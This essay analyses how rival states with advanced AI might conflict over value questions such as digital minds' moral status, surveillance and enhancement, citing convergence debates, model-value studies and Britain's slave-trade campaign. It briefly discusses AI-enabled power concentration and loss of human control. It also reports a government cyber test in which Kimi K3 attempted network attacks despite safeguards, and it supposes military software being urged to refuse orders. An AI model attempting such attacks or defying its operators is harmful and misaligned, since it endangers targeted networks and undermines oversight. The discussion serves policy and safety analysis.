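# Rival states with advanced AI and incompatible answers to value questions

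## What does it mean for a state to settle a value question with the help of AI?

Governments routinely decide moral questions, such as when doctors may end life support, what punishments a court may impose and which treatments a parent may refuse for a child. They often reach different answers, and these differences usually persist without much trouble.

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) strains that arrangement. It raises moral questions that legislatures have hardly had to face, such as what people owe to software that may have feelings. It also gives governments a new way to work out an answer, apply it to millions of cases and press it on other countries. If several powerful states have such systems and reach conflicting answers, they might live with the conflict, negotiate over it or fight over it. The conflict would remain even if engineers had removed the best-known worry about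 AI, that it will escape the control of the people who run it, because the conflict starts from what those people want.

### Intent alignment and the operator

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, whatever the operator's values are. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the phrase in this sense on the podcast AXRP (2021), describing an aligned system as one that is "trying to do what we want it to do". The definition concerns only the system's aim, so a system that misreads a minister's request and drafts the wrong regulation is still intent-aligned if it was trying to draft the right one. A system is also intent-aligned if it helps a minister persecute a minority because the minister wants it to.

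When the operator is a state, the president, the legislature, a ministry and the company that trained the model may all want different things, and the people who build the system have to decide whose instructions prevail. "What the operator wants" is also ambiguous. It could mean the literal instruction, the purpose behind it, or what the operator would want after learning more and thinking for longer. An AI can therefore count as intent-aligned whether a government asks it only to obey, which gets present policy carried out faster, or asks it to work out what the government would think on reflection, which may produce advice that contradicts that policy.

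The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that such systems would themselves create catastrophic risks. A system that is far more intelligent than any human and always tries to do what its operators want gives those operators great power. With a monopoly or near-monopoly on such systems, they might hold more power than any existing technology confers, including nuclear weapons. The first operators might use it well, for example to reduce poverty. But power can corrupt them, and other people will eventually take their place, so Friederich thinks serious and lasting misuse is probable in time and perhaps inevitable. He suggests that the system could serve as a weapon more versatile and selective than a nuclear arsenal, or that a dictator could use it to remove domestic opponents through surveillance and foreign rivals through military superiority. A ruler could also give it so much authority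 for the sake of efficiency that humans lose control after all. He concedes that each of these scenarios is very speculative, but he thinks some outcome of this kind is likely.

On his account, the danger from operators also lasts longer than the danger from systems with aims of their own. Learning to build reliably obedient systems would largely remove the second danger, but operators could still misuse those systems for as long as they exist.

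Refusal is the part of this argument that matters most for moral questions. Friederich compares an AI system aligned with a political leader to an army or police force that puts the leader's intentions above the legal limits on the leader's power. A government that wants to impose an unpopular moral rule today needs the cooperation of clerks, police officers and judges, and some of them will refuse, whereas intent-aligned software would not.

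The consequences depend on how concentrated the power is. If several states hold comparable systems, they may keep one another in check, though Friederich doubts this. Nuclear deterrence has held so far partly because the use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable, whereas an attack carried out with AI could be covert and deniable. He proposes that liberal democracies build AI that respects human and civil rights, serves no particular person's intentions, and is somewhat independent of whoever governs, as universities and constitutional courts are. This would leave the disagreement between states in place, a difficulty he recognizes. Admitting governments that reject those rights would weaken the project's protections, but those governments will build their own systems if they are excluded.

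### Value questions and value settlements

A value question is a question about what is good, right or permissible that facts alone do not answer. Examples include whether digital minds have moral status, how far humans may enhance themselves, and how closely a state may watch its citizens. A digital mind is a software system that may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a person does.

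Facts are relevant to all three. For example, researchers could measure how many burglaries a camera network prevents and how many people stop attending protests because of it. But a government can't determine by measurement how many prevented burglaries would justify one person no longer attending protests. That doesn't imply that all answers are equally good. Philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers, and the definition is neutral on this.

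A state has to act on value questions before philosophers resolve them. Its value settlement is its working answer to one of these questions, as expressed in law, policy and the instructions it gives its AI. Doing nothing is usually a settlement too. If no rule protects digital minds, for example, their owners are free to delete them.

Suppose a legislature concludes that some software systems have interests that count. It could make it an offence to delete one without a hearing, or appoint guardians who can sue on its behalf. The government could fund only laboratories that meet a welfare standard, and instruct its own AI systems to include the welfare of digital minds when they compare options in a budget or a war plan. A rival government might treat all software as property, buy whatever is cheapest and tell its planning systems to give digital minds a weight of zero. That weight would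 affect the systems' recommendations even if it appeared in no statute.

Enhancement would probably require a state to draw more lines. A law could let parents select embryos for disease resistance but not for intelligence. A health ministry could pay for memory implants for dementia patients but refuse them to students, while another country's ministry paid for both to make its workforce more productive. Someone would also have to tell the medical AI where treatment ends and enhancement begins, because doctors and patients would constantly ask it.

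A state could settle most of a value question about surveillance through the instructions it gives its software. For example, a statute might require a warrant before an officer reads a citizen's messages, but have no provision for software that scans everyone's messages and alerts an officer to a few. Whether the state is watching the whole population depends on what officials have set the software to look for and how likely a match must be before it raises an alert. Officials could change either setting overnight, without a vote, and apply the change everywhere at once, whereas thousands of officials would each interpret a new law a little differently.

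Ministers may also use AI earlier, before they draft a rule, by asking a system for the best arguments on each side or simply for the right answer. If the same system then applies the rule, a slant in its advice can pass into practice with few people able to notice.

When a government settles a value question, its citizens may not share its answer. In the United States, federal and state governments disagree even about who should decide. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had signed a law that defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and prohibits them when a companion chatbot interacts with anyone under 18. The state's attorney general can sue developers who break it, and the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. President Donald Trump had warned states not to regulate AI. With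 this law, New York settled a small value question, how a company's software may behave towards a child, by constraining the software directly.

"The American answer" to a value question may therefore be a compromise, one faction's victory or no single position. Where a government suppresses dissent, outsiders will find disagreement harder to see, but it may still exist. Such disagreement matters to rival states because a settlement that half the population opposes may not survive a change of government, so a rival might prefer to wait or to help the opposition.

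### How far two answers can conflict

Some differences between states never cause conflict. For example, one state may license a memory implant while another bans it. The people of each country live under their own rule, and neither government has a complaint about the other.

Perhaps more often, the effects of a rule cross the border. Parents in the state that bans embryo selection for intelligence may fly to the state that allows it, and their own government has to decide how to treat them when they return. Employers may move to where the enhanced workers are. A system that scans every message a state's citizens receive also scans messages from foreigners. A government can object to these effects on its own people without objecting to the other state's principles. Governments have long experience with similar conflicts, such as those over river pollution and tax havens.

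Conflict is deepest when a government holds that its rule binds everyone. A government that believes deleting a digital mind is killing has a reason to care about deletions in a foreign data centre, even if they affect none of its citizens. Blocking cross-border effects or paying compensation for them doesn't address its objection, which is to the act itself, wherever it happens.

The seriousness of a conflict depends on more than its topic. Two states could disagree about digital minds for years without friction if each kept its software at home and treated the matter as domestic. The dispute could become more serious if people began copying digital minds from one state to the other, and more serious still if one government came to see the other's data centres as sites of mass killing. Even then, a government can believe that a rule binds everyone without believing that it should enforce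 the rule everywhere. Many people think a foreign practice is wrong but that a war to stop it would be worse.

Several outcomes are then possible between the two states. Under coexistence, each keeps its own answer and tolerates the other's. In bargaining, each gives up something it values less for something it values more. In ideological competition, each tries to win other governments and populations over to its answer by persuasion, example and pressure short of force. In war, at least one side tries to get its way by force. Under dominance, one state has become strong enough to impose its answer on the rest, whether or not it fought a war to become so. These outcomes can overlap or follow one another. For example, two states might bargain over surveillance while they compete over enhancement.

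### The United States and China

The United States and China are the usual example because they have the most advanced AI and very different political systems. *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker kept by the research group Epoch AI, puts the two countries "far ahead of everyone else". The reasoning doesn't depend on the rivals being these two states. Their governments have begun to discuss AI with each other.

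China is not far behind the United States in publicly available models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the American proprietary frontier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they keep private, in which case the real gap is wider.

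Earlier, in April, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a larger gap, with DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate was for a different model on different tests, so the two figures don't show that China made up five months between spring and winter.

A model can lag further in particular abilities than its overall score suggests. In July, British and American government bodies jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The test also illustrates how AI can serve whoever operates it, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and the testers ran the American models with their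 system-level safeguards switched off.

The widest gap is in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. It expects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American competitor Nvidia. Computing power limits how many copies of a model a government can run at once. If AI comes to do much of the work of ministries, laboratories and armies, a state whose models are only three months behind could still run far fewer copies than its rival.

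## Would states advised by AI reach the same answers?

Conflicting value settlements would stop being a problem if good advice led every state to the same answer. This would require moral convergence, in which people or states with different starting values come to hold the same ones. AI might bring it about by correcting governments' mistakes, but only if those mistakes cause most of their disagreements.

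### Better facts and better reasoning

Many moral disputes are partly disputes about facts. Two legislators may vote differently on euthanasia only because one expects doctors to start pressing disabled patients to die and the other doesn't. Evidence from countries that allow euthanasia could reduce their disagreement, and an AI adviser could gather and analyse it faster than a commission could. Two governments could likewise disagree about digital minds mainly because one thinks the software feels something and the other thinks it only produces sentences about feeling. This question is much harder, but it is also at least partly factual.

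Other disputes come from reasoning errors that people would admit once someone pointed them out. For example, a ministry might condemn a rival's message scanning on a principle that also applies to its own.

Human limitations may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested that the oldest problems of philosophy remain unsolved because the human brain is poorly suited to them. He compared the best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, which only just manage it. AI systems might do this work well, and could do a great deal of it.

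History also gives some reason to hope that states would reach the same answers. Over the past few centuries, many societies abolished slavery and extended rights to women, and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies. If people made these changes because they had become better educated and reasoned more carefully, better advice might move states further in the same direction.

### Why more reflection might not bring agreement

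In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill reply in detail to this optimism. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and pursuing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI will probably remove many factual and logical errors, but they doubt that general agreement would follow.

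One reason is that present agreement is largely about instrumental goods, such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose and which people with very different outlooks all value. Hedonists, who think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, want to cure diseases, and so do people who think a life goes well to the extent that a person's preferences are satisfied. With enough technology, the two groups would favor very different lives. A hedonist might aim for continuous bliss with hardly any preferences left, which someone in the other group could consider a poor life. States could come to disagree in a similar way. Two governments that pay for dementia treatment have no disagreement about it today, but if implants used to treat dementia could also reshape a healthy person's character, each government would have to decide what sort of people it wanted.

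Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, which may be the only reason their views are close. AI would let them reflect further, and it would add new ways to diverge, since people could alter their own minds or consult systems with different training and personalities.

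The analogy assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. If some moral arguments are better than others and careful thinkers tend to notice which, reflection is more like walking down into the same valley, and a longer walk would bring people closer together. So the analogy illustrates the pessimistic view but gives it little independent support.

### If moral questions have correct answers, and if they don't

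Whether reflective people tend toward the same moral views depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists think moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what anyone believes or wants. If they are right, capable advisers in Washington and Beijing might find the same answers, much as mathematicians in both cities accept the same proofs.

Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that realism makes shared beliefs more likely, but they think it makes people less likely to act on them. The correct view could strike most people as alien, because nothing guarantees that it resembles what they already want. How people would respond depends on how moral belief connects to motivation. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong has some motive to avoid it. If they are right, leaders who suspect that the truth would require sacrifices have a reason not to ask for it.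 Externalists hold that a person can accept a moral conclusion and have no motivation to act on it. If they are right, a government could learn from its AI that its data centres contain millions of suffering minds, believe this, and keep the centres running because it would lose its military lead by shutting them down.

Antirealists deny that such independent answers exist. A common version of their view is that what is right for a person is what that person would want after ideal reflection. This makes it easier for people to care about the answer, since it comes from their own values, but it removes the main reason to expect everyone to reach the same one.

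Agreement is difficult because ethics has many free parameters, which are choices that consistency and correct facts leave open. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible in total, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People who value other things too, such as beauty or equality, would also have to agree on how much of one value to give up for another. Reflection has free parameters as well, such as how much weight to give an intuition against a simple theory and how far people are willing to move from their present views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too weak to settle all these choices, and they compare the task to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

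Two states could both accept that digital minds count and still disagree about whether a million identical copies of one mind count once or a million times. Legislatures would face such choices quickly. A planning system has to use some number, and the two numbers would lead to very different budgets.

But Moorhouse and MacAskill apply a demanding test. They ask whether most people with power would converge on the correct view, and be motivated by it, closely enough to produce a nearly ideal future, which they believe requires getting many details right. Rival states need much less agreement to avoid conflict. If both treated the torture of a digital mind as a crime, they could differ about which experiences are best and have little to fight over. The essay gives good reasons to think disagreement would persist even with better advice, but how dangerous it would be is a separate question.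 Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade between moral views.

### Have values been converging?

Past convergence is a good guide to the future only if its causes persist. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several causes that might not last. Liberal values may have spread because of who happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. Those values may have suited economies that depended on educated workers, whom AI could make unnecessary. Or countries may have conformed in order to trade and avoid war.

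Pressure to conform has changed moral views before. The Mormon church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. British pressure led many countries to abolish the slave trade. States with the most advanced AI would be the hardest to pressure, so they are the least likely to converge this way.

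Many groups also won better treatment through protests, strikes and persuasion. Digital minds may never demand it, because developers could design them not to complain.

Survey evidence doesn't show steady convergence either. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries that had taken part in the World Values Survey more than once since it began in 1981. Countries' average answers became more widely spread over time on 27 of the 40 questions that appeared in every round.

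Differences between countries' answers grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. Between the survey's first and last rounds, they rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on whether euthanasia is. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest round, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

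Similar economic growth did not close the gaps in values between societies. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled from about $25,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half.

Despite this pattern, countries' values may eventually converge, though the evidence is mixed. *Cultures and Persons*, a paper on cultural differences, reports analyses in which values that favour individual freedom rose in almost every nation sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. If countries are changing in the same direction at different speeds, the slower ones may catch up. Jackson and Medvedev found that divergence had slowed, with no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s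 in a fixed set of 33 countries. They also found that neighbouring countries had grown more alike. But on the seven questions that diverged most, average answers in Asia and Africa hardly moved, which fits poorly with the idea that countries are all changing in the same direction.

They also found that countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a government using AI to build consensus at home could move further from its rivals.

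The survey records what citizens thought, mostly before they had any AI to consult, so it can't show what they would think after long reflection with a good adviser. But it is evidence against the idea that trade, wealth and contact will bring values together on their own.

### What today's models express

If the models that advise rival governments express different values, their advice may differ from the start. Two studies offer conflicting evidence on whether American and Chinese models express different values.

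In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as politicians and activists, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourable the writer seemed towards the person. They chose this indirect method because models answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently.

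Buyl and colleagues found that models tended to favour people whose politics matched the region that produced them. The most striking regional difference was between models from Arab countries and all the others. American models working in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models working in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive views than Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was, and Baidu's model was closer to official Chinese positions than Alibaba's. The researchers did not identify the causes, which could include the choice of training text, state propaganda within it, and developers' later training to shape a model's behaviour.

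*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten American and ten Chinese models on two questionnaires, one with 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and one with 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. Each model answered each questionnaire 20 times under every combination of language and assigned nationality. The researchers compared these answers with those of about 1,000 Chinese and American people for the first questionnaire and about 5,000 for the second. They looked at which items each respondent rated higher or lower than the other items, so that a general tendency to give high scores would not affect the result.

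All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the tilt was only about a tenth smaller in Chinese models than in American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the tilt slightly. The models resembled Americans in rating homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and in putting great weight on care for others. Haslett and colleagues suspect the causes include the large share of English text on the internet, Chinese developers' use of American models' output as training material, and a common practice of training models to be harmless. Five models refused to answer some survey questions, including one about abortion, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis of that questionnaire.

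The two results are compatible. A model can have an American-sounding view of divorce and still describe a Hong Kong dissident as Beijing would. Developers in both countries train on much of the same text, which may give their models similar views on everyday morality. But a government has more reason to care how a model talks about its leaders and opponents. If so, models would agree most on questions that governments have left alone. Governments might leave questions about digital minds alone at first, then intervene once money or security depended on the answers.

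Neither experiment tested deliberation. Haslett and colleagues told the models to reply with only a number, and Buyl and colleagues measured the tone of short biographies. Both used models that developers have since replaced. To find out where deliberation leads, researchers would have to give models from rival countries the same moral dispute and the same evidence, let them argue at length from different starting instructions, and record whether their conclusions moved closer. Even if the conclusions did move closer, it would be hard to say why, because models with similar training may share blind spots.

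### Governments choose their advisers

A government also has to want the advice. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, rarely whether it is mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to treat AI advisers similarly. Some will allow reflection only within fixed limits, such as a religion or the interests of one nation. Others will see no reason to accept conclusions they find repellent, even if their future selves would reach them. Explaining the arguments may not help. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to trying to persuade a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

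States have further reasons to avoid open-ended inquiry. A ruling party that claims authority from a doctrine risks its position if it asks an AI whether the doctrine is true, and an elected government risks losing the next election if it adopts a conclusion that voters haven't reached. An intent-aligned system will respect such limits if its operator wants it to. AI advice therefore seems most likely to bring governments to agreement where the dispute is largely factual and neither side's legitimacy depends on the answer.

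China and the United States already try to control the values their models express. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules in July 2023 that require Chinese language models to uphold "core socialist values". The twelve official values include patriotism and harmony but also freedom, equality and the rule of law, so officials have plenty of room to interpret them. Haslett and colleagues treated the requirement as still in force in December 2025, but their results suggest it has had little effect on the everyday moral views that models express. Enforcement of China's AI rules in general has since become stricter. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributed this mainly to requirements to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

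The American rule is narrower. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, so companies may sell other models to the public. The order requires the models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

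Officials must decide which views count as ideology before they can call a model neutral. For example, Harper (2026) noted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the order forbids models to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Someone who regards equal inclusion as a basic moral requirement would not call a model that lacks it neutral. Tijl De Bie, who worked on the study of 19 models, went further, arguing in Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved".

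The order remains in effect, and agencies are still implementing it. Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office, told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) to put the two principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. His memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The Department of Energy adopted the policy in May 2026 through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). On 20 October, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language.

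Enforcement may be weak. Hickok (2026) objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate their own models and does little to check existing contracts. But an agency that wants more information can ask where a developer trained its model and what it changed to comply with another government's regulations. A company that sold in both the United States and China would have to build core socialist values into its Chinese version, and an American agency could ask whether any of those changes were also in the version it was being offered.

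## Can a state's answer stay inside its borders?

Governments that keep disagreeing might each apply their own answer only at home. That would work if a country's rules affected nobody abroad and nobody abroad minded what they allowed. Suppose a strict state protects digital minds by law and a permissive state treats them as property. The permissive state's choice could still affect the strict one in several ways, most of which have a precedent in the nineteenth century, when Britain gave up the slave trade and its rivals did not.

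### How one state's rule affects another

The strict state might first notice the effect on its security. If its law limits how hard anyone may work a digital mind, or forbids deleting one when a job is done, it will get less work out of the same chips than a rival without such limits. The rival could put the extra work into weapons design or hacking.

If the permissive state's army and power grid ran on software, its government might worry too, fearing that a foreign power would urge the software to refuse orders. Intent-aligned software should ignore such appeals, but its operators could not be certain that it would. Several French newspapers raised a similar fear in 1845, warning that Britain would stir up slave revolts in French colonies if the two countries went to war, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999).

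Protection also costs money. In the 35 years after Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, sugar output in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly 25%, while output in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. Yet Britain did not return to slave labour, so a state can keep a costly moral rule for decades even when its competitors profit from not following it.

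AI would make this pressure much stronger. British West Indian sugar was worth about 4% of Britain's national income, while software might eventually do most of an economy's work. Planters also needed years to expand, but a company in the permissive state could copy a digital worker in minutes and sell its labour online to customers in the strict state.

A foreign example can change minds too. If the strict state appointed legal guardians for software, people in the permissive state might ask why their software had none. Some British abolitionists feared the opposite influence. The minister Russell Lant Carpenter argued in 1851 that "either we must endeavor to reform America, or America will corrupt us". An example can also repel people. After revolutionary France abolished slavery, British conservatives associated abolition with revolution, and the British movement took more than ten years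 to recover. AI would strengthen the influence of foreign examples if the systems people consult every day carried one country's values into another.

People and software can also move. Slave traders evaded Britain's treaties by sailing under the flag of a country that had not let the Royal Navy search its ships. Owners of digital minds could move them over the internet to servers in the permissive state, and there would be no physical shipment for customs officers to inspect. If the software were an open-weight model, people in both countries might already have it.

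Software could also travel in the other direction. Kaufmann and Pape read a 1772 court case as freeing any slave who touched British soil. The strict state could adopt the same rule for digital minds that reached its servers. But software usually moves by copying, so the strict state might protect a new copy while the original, still unfree, kept working abroad.

Some places, such as the high seas and outer space, belong to no state. When British patrols stopped foreign ships at sea, observers in France and the United States suspected that Britain really wanted to control ocean trade. Similar suspicions could arise in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory there, but each state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers. The permissive state's law would therefore apply aboard its orbiting data centres, much as a country's law applies aboard its ships.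 This would matter more if AI made building in space cheap, though nobody knows how much computing will move there.

Tariffs, firewalls and a larger defence budget could reduce many of these effects, but not the strict state's concern for the digital minds. AI strengthens this concern because it creates the minds in question and could create them in huge numbers. If a foreign company ran a billion digital minds, a government that regarded each one as a person would see about three times the population of the United States held as property.

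### Preferences about other people's lives

The strict state's wish to protect minds abroad is an external preference, meaning a preference about what others do or receive. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished external preferences from personal ones in a 1977 book, and *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) examines the distinction. Dworkin's example was a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant's preference for the policy is personal if he favours it because it improves his own chances, and external if he favours it out of contempt for black people. External preferences can also be kind, such as a wish that members of one's own group do well.

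Dworkin argued that when a government weighs citizens' preferences, it should ignore the external ones. Otherwise a person's prospects would depend partly on how much other people respected him or liked the way he lived. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that ignoring these preferences denies equal concern to the people who hold them.

Dworkin's rule cannot settle a dispute between states about digital minds, even though it looks like a defence of sovereignty. Applied to states, it would count each government's wishes for its own territory but not for its neighbour's. But someone who applied the rule to slavery could ignore everything the British abolitionists wanted and still condemn slavery, because the slaves' own wish to be free was a personal preference. The strict state could likewise argue that it is only asking its rival to count the digital minds' own preferences.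 The permissive state would reply that digital minds have no preferences that matter. Both governments could accept Dworkin's rule and still disagree, because they have to decide who counts before they can apply it.

### Sen's paradox with two states

External preferences can also make sovereignty work badly for both sides. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that no method of collective choice can meet two apparently modest requirements for every possible set of preferences: letting each person decide some private matters, and choosing one option over another whenever everyone prefers it. Economists call the second requirement the Pareto principle.

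Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of the prude's shock, and his second choice is to read it himself. If each decides only what he reads, the lewd man reads the book and the prude does not, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

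The same thing can happen to two states. Suppose a company plans one large facility for running digital minds, and it can build in the strict state (a), in the permissive state (b) or nowhere (c). The strict state would prefer no facility, but it would rather host and oversee one than leave it to its rival. The permissive state most wants its rival to adopt its view, and a facility in the strict state would show that the strict state had relaxed its ban.

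| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict state | Nowhere (c) | In the strict state (a) | In the permissive state (b) |
| Permissive state | In the strict state (a) | In the permissive state (b) | Nowhere (c) |

If each state decides what happens on its own soil, the strict state refuses the facility because it prefers no facility to hosting one. The permissive state accepts it because it prefers hosting the facility to having none. The facility is therefore built in the permissive state, although both states would prefer it to be in the strict state.

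Ranking outcomes by both sovereignty and unanimous preferences produces a cycle, so no outcome is best. Outcome a is better than b because both states prefer it. Outcome b is better than c because the permissive state may build on its own land. And c is better than a because the strict state may refuse to build.

The external preferences cause the problem. If each government cared only about its own territory, the strict state would be equally content with b and c, the permissive state would rank b first, and letting each decide would suit them both. So sovereignty divides up decisions well when states mostly want to run their own affairs, but less well when they care about each other's.

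The paradox requires both states to care more about the other's territory than about their own, which is probably rare. A permissive state that mainly wanted the jobs would rank b above a, and then no outcome would be better than b for both. But the strict state would still get the outcome it likes least and have a reason to threaten or pay its rival.

### Gibbard's reply

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. As Chang explains, the prude could agree to read the book if the lewd man agreed not to. In the two-state case, the strict state would agree to host and supervise the facility, and the permissive state would promise not to build one. Neither would lose sovereignty by making this treaty. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued that a protected sphere guards people against unwanted interference but does not stop them from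 trading what is in it. If each side got more of what it thought good, the treaty would also be a moral trade.

Sen objected that the lewd man could not make sure that the prude actually read the book. States would face a harder version of this problem. The permissive state would have to trust that the facility on its rival's territory was running as agreed, and the strict state would have to trust that the permissive state had no hidden facility. Chang answers that such difficulties make the trade hard to carry out but not undesirable. That is a fair answer to a question about ethics, but it gives little help to two governments with no court to enforce their agreement.

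Sen also suggested that either man might refuse on principle to trade. A permissive state that believed strongly in non-interference might likewise decline to ask its rival to change. Chang replies that such a state does not, all things considered, prefer a to b, so the paradox disappears.

Bluffing is a more serious problem for states. In *Collective Rationality — Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (1976), Karni showed that people can gain under Gibbard's scheme by misstating what they want. He used Gibbard's example of Edwin and Angelina. Edwin would like to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. If both are honest, they stay single. But if Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin waives his right to stay single and marries her.

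The permissive state could use the same trick. Suppose it would rather have no facility than pay for one on its own soil. If it admitted this, the company would build nowhere. But it could frighten the strict state into hosting the facility by announcing that it was about to build one itself. The strict state could bluff in return by claiming that it preferred to have the facility abroad. The permissive state would then have to build a facility it didn't want or back down. Karni concluded that the result depends on the parties' personalities, what they know and the rules of the negotiation. Whether the result is just depends on one's view of outcomes reached through threats and cheating.

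### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

If the strict state could not get an agreement, it might turn to force, though one could object that states rarely make large sacrifices to right wrongs done to foreigners. The best-known counterexample is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade from 1807 to 1867, which Kaufmann and Pape describe as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

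Britain, whose ships had carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, began by banning its own slave trade in 1807. Parliament voted in 1833 to emancipate the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies, and they became fully free in 1838. British abolitionists expected other countries to follow. By 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all agreed in principle to end the trade, but none had accepted terms that would have stopped slavers from using its flag.

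Britain therefore used bargaining, bribes and threats to seek treaties that would let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships and set up joint courts to try the crews. The courts would be able to condemn a ship fitted out for slaving even if it carried no slaves. When weaker countries held out, Britain used force. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships in a short undeclared war, after which Brazil enforced its own ban. Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867.

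At the peak of the campaign, around 1850, more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. The post describes the patrols as at best modestly successful and gives more weight to Brazil's 1850 ban on slave imports. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, but they count the Brazilian and Cuban bans as results of British coercion. Both accounts suggest that threatening the governments that allowed slave imports achieved more than intercepting ships.

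About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly of disease. The searches also damaged relations with other powers. There was a war scare with the United States in 1841, and French anger over the searches forced Britain to suspend its search agreement with France in 1845. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. For comparison, untied development aid from rich countries averaged 0.23% of their national product between 1975 and 1996.

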